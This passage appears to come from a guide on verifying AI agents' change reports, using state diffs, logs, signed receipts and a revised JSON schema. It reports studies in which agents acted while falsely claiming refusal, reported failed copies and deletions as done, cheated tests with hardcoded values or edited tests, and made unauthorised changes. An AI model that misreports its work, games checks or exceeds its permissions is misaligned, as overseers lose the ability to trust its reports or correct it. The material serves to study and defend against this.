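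A change report needs only the first four steps, since it should list permitted changes too. Saving a database of 10,633 rows took about 0.3 seconds, so a developer could do it for every task. But the query software that Khurdi used returns only 100 rows by default, without warning, so a copy made without raising the limit would have left out most of a large table.

One of the 20 tasks asked the agent to reopen an incident and advance a planned change to a computer system. The change needed approval from an advisory board, and the database showed none. The agent was supposed to reopen the incident, leave the change alone and write a line declaring its refusal. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B advanced the change and also declared that it had refused. Anyone who graded those runs by the agent's words would have marked them as safe.

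Other models mostly didn't do the same, though Khurdi had expected them to. Of the 16 runs in which gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek V3.2 did damage on this task, only one included a refusal. False refusals may be limited to one family of models.

Three models that Khurdi had kept aside for the final test did damage on this task 20 times. In 18 of those runs, they edited the description, the closing notes, the implementation plan or a work note, and never touched the status field that the task was about. All 18 passed the task's success check, which tested only whether the incident had been reopened and whether the change still had its old status. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the whole state of the environment and counting as a side effect any change that no rule explains. A developer who checks a change report should also compare the whole state,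 because looking only in the invoice folders would never reveal the sharing setting on their parent.

No combination of model and task in AgentRelBench did damage on every run. Among 13 combinations that did damage at least once, on average 80% of runs did no damage. A developer who checks a few reports before release and finds them accurate therefore hasn't learned much, and it is safer to run the comparison after every task.

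#### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Khurdi's results also help with choosing weights. Some damage is irreversible because the available tools can't undo it, as with deletions and messages sent to other people. Other damage is irreversible because of what the act meant. For example, resetting the status of the unapproved change doesn't supply the approval it never had. The sharing setting in the invoice task is similar, because restoring it doesn't undo the exposure. A developer who based the weights only on whether a tool can reverse the action would give the sharing change too little weight.

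AgentRelBench scores a run by its most severe change and ignores how many rows the agent altered. In one run, the agent reassigned 189 cases unrelated to the task, and the run still scored "low" because reassigning a single case is a minor change. Adding up points, as in the invoice example, avoids that problem but lets many trivial omissions outweigh one grave one. Both the total and the worst single omission are worth recording.

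### When to look

The accuracy of a state diff depends on when it is taken. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested seven models on a live data service that keeps files at several sites. Each model tried eight times to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program monitored the target site until a 30-second deadline.

The file did not arrive in time in 23 of the 56 runs, and the agents reported success in 21 of those. If the software had ignored the agents' reports and read the state of the service once, when each report came in, it would have wrongly accepted 1 of the 56 runs.

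Nearly all of the agents that reported falsely had looked at something first:

| What the agent read before its false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing had arrived at the target | 6 |
| The service had accepted the transfer job | 5 |
| The file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The folder's total size, which included other files | 4 |
| The agent didn't check | 1 |

In a follow-up, the researchers gave agents the exact target and deadline and told them to keep checking. This cut the number of missed deadlines from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported 6 of those 8 as complete.

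Deletions were much harder to verify. The task was to remove a file from every site, and it failed in 16 of 56 runs. Agents claimed success in 12 of these, and a single reading at the time of the report would have passed 9. This may be because a file's path can disappear while some site still holds its data. A single check when the agent finishes may therefore confirm an incomplete deletion. On a service that takes time to update, the software should check again later and mark the report's entry as uncertain until then.

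Having another language model read the transcript was not a good substitute. It accepted none of the failed copies, but it also accepted only 13 of the 33 successful ones and none of the 40 successful deletions. Yang and colleagues' detector did far better on coding reports, but it too relies only on the log.

### What a state diff leaves out

Comparing the shared drive before and after the invoice task wouldn't reveal the email. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent did its task, but the email's twelve recipients matter in a change report.

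A reader can check the entries against the execution log. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), software extracts each successful change from the log and records the tool, the action, the item, the fields that changed and whether the change reached anyone outside the workspace. Across 2,211 runs on email, calendar and ticket tasks, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% of runs outsiders could see such a change. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first.

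A log of tool calls doesn't necessarily show what those calls set off. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically, which creates a notification. The log contains the update, and rereading the invoice confirms it, but neither shows the notification. Before making changes permanent, the paper's system, EffectMatch, records every write to every table that the triggers can reach and compares these writes with what the application approved. EffectMatch rejected all 27 test runs in which triggers had added, removed or altered data, while a rule that inspected only the agent's commands let them all through.

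**Outside services** are harder to check because nobody can copy another company's database before and after the agent acts. EffectMatch labels an outcome "indeterminate" if it can't gather enough evidence, and it holds back any steps that depend on the result. A change report needs an equivalent value for entries that can't be confirmed.

**Changes by other people** create the opposite problem, because a diff will attribute them to the agent. If a colleague deletes a file while the agent is working, the software will list four deletions. Researchers usually avoid this by isolating the agent. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own environment, EffectMatch locks the tables until it has finished, and *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system in which each coding agent works on its own copy of the files. A company can't lock its finance drive for an hour, but it can give the agent a separate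 account and pick out that account's changes in the drive's activity history. Even then, a change that the log shows as failed may be the agent's, because a response can time out after the write has gone through, as Zheng, Long and Yao point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

**Items made and removed**, such as the invoice agent's temporary script, leave no difference between start and finish. Comparing the files after every command will catch most of them, and the file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* does this automatically. This comparison can still miss a file that a single command creates and deletes. *AgentSpy* (2026) instead logs the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system. These entries name the file, host or program involved, but there are far too many entries for a person to read.

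#### The log can be incomplete too

The log may record that the agent called a database but not the query it sent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. If a log entry contains only "delete tool called", a reader can't use it to confirm which invoices were deleted.

Some actions don't appear in the log at all. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, kept a second record outside the software that ran the agents and compared it with the software's own log. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log from SWE-agent, a widely used program, lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected replies that contained several calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, and had saved neither the reply nor the rejection. These calls changed nothing, because SWE-agent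 never carried them out, but a reader could not tell from the logs that anything was missing.

Diffs and logs miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *EvoUndo* (2026) defines an action's effects as everything found in either the state diff or the execution trace. In a test, this method found the missing effect in all 300 deliberately incomplete lists of effects and raised no false alarms on 300 complete lists. The result doesn't extend to outside processes or network activity.

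### If software can make the list, why ask the agent?

One objection to change reports is that software able to check the entries could have written them. The objection is right about the items themselves. A list built from a diff and a log is more reliable than one the agent writes from memory, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent thought a change was worth mentioning. Zhang and colleagues, who developed EffectMatch, similarly argue that validation becomes "self-attestation" if the agent supplies the account of what happened.

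As with the supposed duplicates, however, a diff doesn't show why the agent made a change.

Experiments with coding agents suggest that such explanations can be useful. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a program that blocks each shell command until the model has given the type of action and a reason for it. The program then compares the files before and after each call to check whether the stated type was correct. The researchers gave two models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs.

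Agents disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in 44 of the 49. One wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". A diff would have shown the table but not its purpose. The automatic check found a false type in only 3 runs, and the agents' stated reasons had already revealed the cheating in all 3. The check was at some disadvantage, because agents did most of their editing with file tools, for which the program didn't require them to state a type.

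The reasons were not always informative. In three of the five remaining runs, the agent edited a test and wrote only that the test was wrong. The agents gave their reasons just before each action, when the details were in view, so reasons written at the end of a long task may be less accurate.

An agent may also know of effects that no comparison would reveal. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, a coding agent worked out that its change could cause a server error for some users if they changed their password and then opened the site on another device. Its progress reports didn't convey this, and a diff couldn't have shown it because the error hadn't happened yet.

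Agents' admissions of partial failure seem fairly trustworthy. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the agents' own records. In nine reports, the agent claimed to have completed something, but its records contradicted the claim. The records contradicted none of the reports in which agents admitted partial failure.

If the agent makes its own list before it sees the software's, the differences also show what it failed to notice. An agent that leaves out the three deletions may not know about them, and so may have relied on the deleted files later in the task. Making a separate list takes extra time, so it probably suits testing and high-stakes work better than everyday use.

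### The divided form

A better design is to divide the form between the software and the agent:

| Part of the report | Who fills it in | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Item, location, action and count | Software | Compare the diff with the log |
| How much of each category the software could check | Software | Review the list of systems it can read |
| Reason for the change | Agent | Compare with the request and the log, where possible |
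| Doubts about the change | Agent | Follow up on the item |
| Effects it suspects but can't see | Agent | Look in the system concerned |

Some tools already provide part of what this check needs. Browser Use, a program for agents that work in a web browser, returns both the model's structured output and a history of its actions, according to *Output Format*. EPISTEME's records come closer to what is needed because they put the model's stated type and reason beside the file changes that the software observed.

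The software should finish its list before the agent adds anything. It can number the items and ask the agent for a reason and any doubts about each one, without letting the agent remove or edit the items. The agent should be able to say when it doesn't recognise a change. An unexplained item may be a colleague's work or a side effect the agent didn't notice, and the user will want to look at it either way.

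The user should see the complete list even if the agent considers everything on it normal. In the YOLO study, one agent saw that a command had altered two configuration files, read them and decided that the changes "appear to be expected validation fixes". The changes were harmful, and they did no lasting damage only because the file system held them for the user to review.

#### Linking entries to the log

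Each entry should point to the evidence for it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) notes that someone can reconstruct an agent's tool calls from a log and still not know which statement in the agent's answer a record supports. A reference number in each entry identifies the supporting record and lets software check the link.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software issues a signed receipt for every tool call. The model is given the receipt's number but not the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. If an answer cites a number that doesn't exist, the agent has invented the call, and if the answer never cites an existing receipt, the agent may have left something out. On 1,200 answers into which Basu had inserted errors, the method caught 91%, including 94.2% of invented tool calls, and it wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. Errors that agents make on their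 own may be harder to catch.

A genuine call number isn't enough, because an agent could cite a call that only read a file as evidence that it had deleted one. The method in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires a claim that something changed to name both the tool call and the place in the final state where the change appears. The software rejects any claim that is missing either reference or fails the check.

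#### The revised schema

In these changes to the basic schema, a minus marks a line to remove and a plus marks a line to add. The "created", "modified", "deleted" and "sent" lines change in the same way as the "other" line.

```diff
-    "other":     { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } }
+    "other":     { "$ref": "#/$defs/category" },
+    "suspected": { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/suspicion" } }

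-  "required": ["created", "modified", "deleted", "sent", "other"],
+  "required": ["created", "modified", "deleted", "sent", "other", "suspected"],

+    "category": {
+      "type": "object",
+      "properties": {
+        "coverage": { "type": "string",
+                      "enum": ["not checked", "partly checked", "checked"] },
+        "items":    { "type": "array", "items": { "$ref": "#/$defs/entry" } }
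+      },
+      "required": ["coverage", "items"],
+      "additionalProperties": false
+    },
+    "suspicion": {
+      "type": "object",
+      "properties": {
+        "effect":  { "type": "string" },
+        "log_ref": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
+      },
+      "required": ["effect", "log_ref"],
+      "additionalProperties": false
+    },

-        "count":      { "type": "integer" },
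-        "reason":     { "type": "string" }
+        "count":      { "type": ["integer", "null"] },
+        "log_ref":    { "type": "string" },
+        "reason":     { "type": ["string", "null"] },
+        "doubt":      { "type": ["string", "null"] }

-      "required": ["identifier", "location", "action", "count", "reason"],
+      "required": ["identifier", "location", "action", "count",
+                   "log_ref", "reason", "doubt"],
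```

The "log_ref" field holds the number of a tool call or, if only the diff revealed the change, the number of a line in the diff. With these changes, the entry for one of the deleted invoices would look like this:

```json
{ "identifier": "INV-0417 (1).pdf", "location": "Finance/Invoices",
  "action": "delete permanently", "count": 1, "log_ref": "call 212",
  "reason": "looked like a duplicate",
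  "doubt": "compared file names only, not contents" }
```

Under "suspected", the agent might write that the drive may have notified members of the Finance folder about the new sharing setting, and cite the call that changed the setting. The software would mark "sent" as "partly checked", because it can read the company's mail log but not the notices that the drive itself sends.

The "coverage" field makes clear what an empty list means. A program reading the report can conclude from an empty "deleted" list that the agent deleted nothing only if the coverage is "checked". If the coverage has either of the other two values, the program should hold the task for review, as it would if the list contained a deletion.
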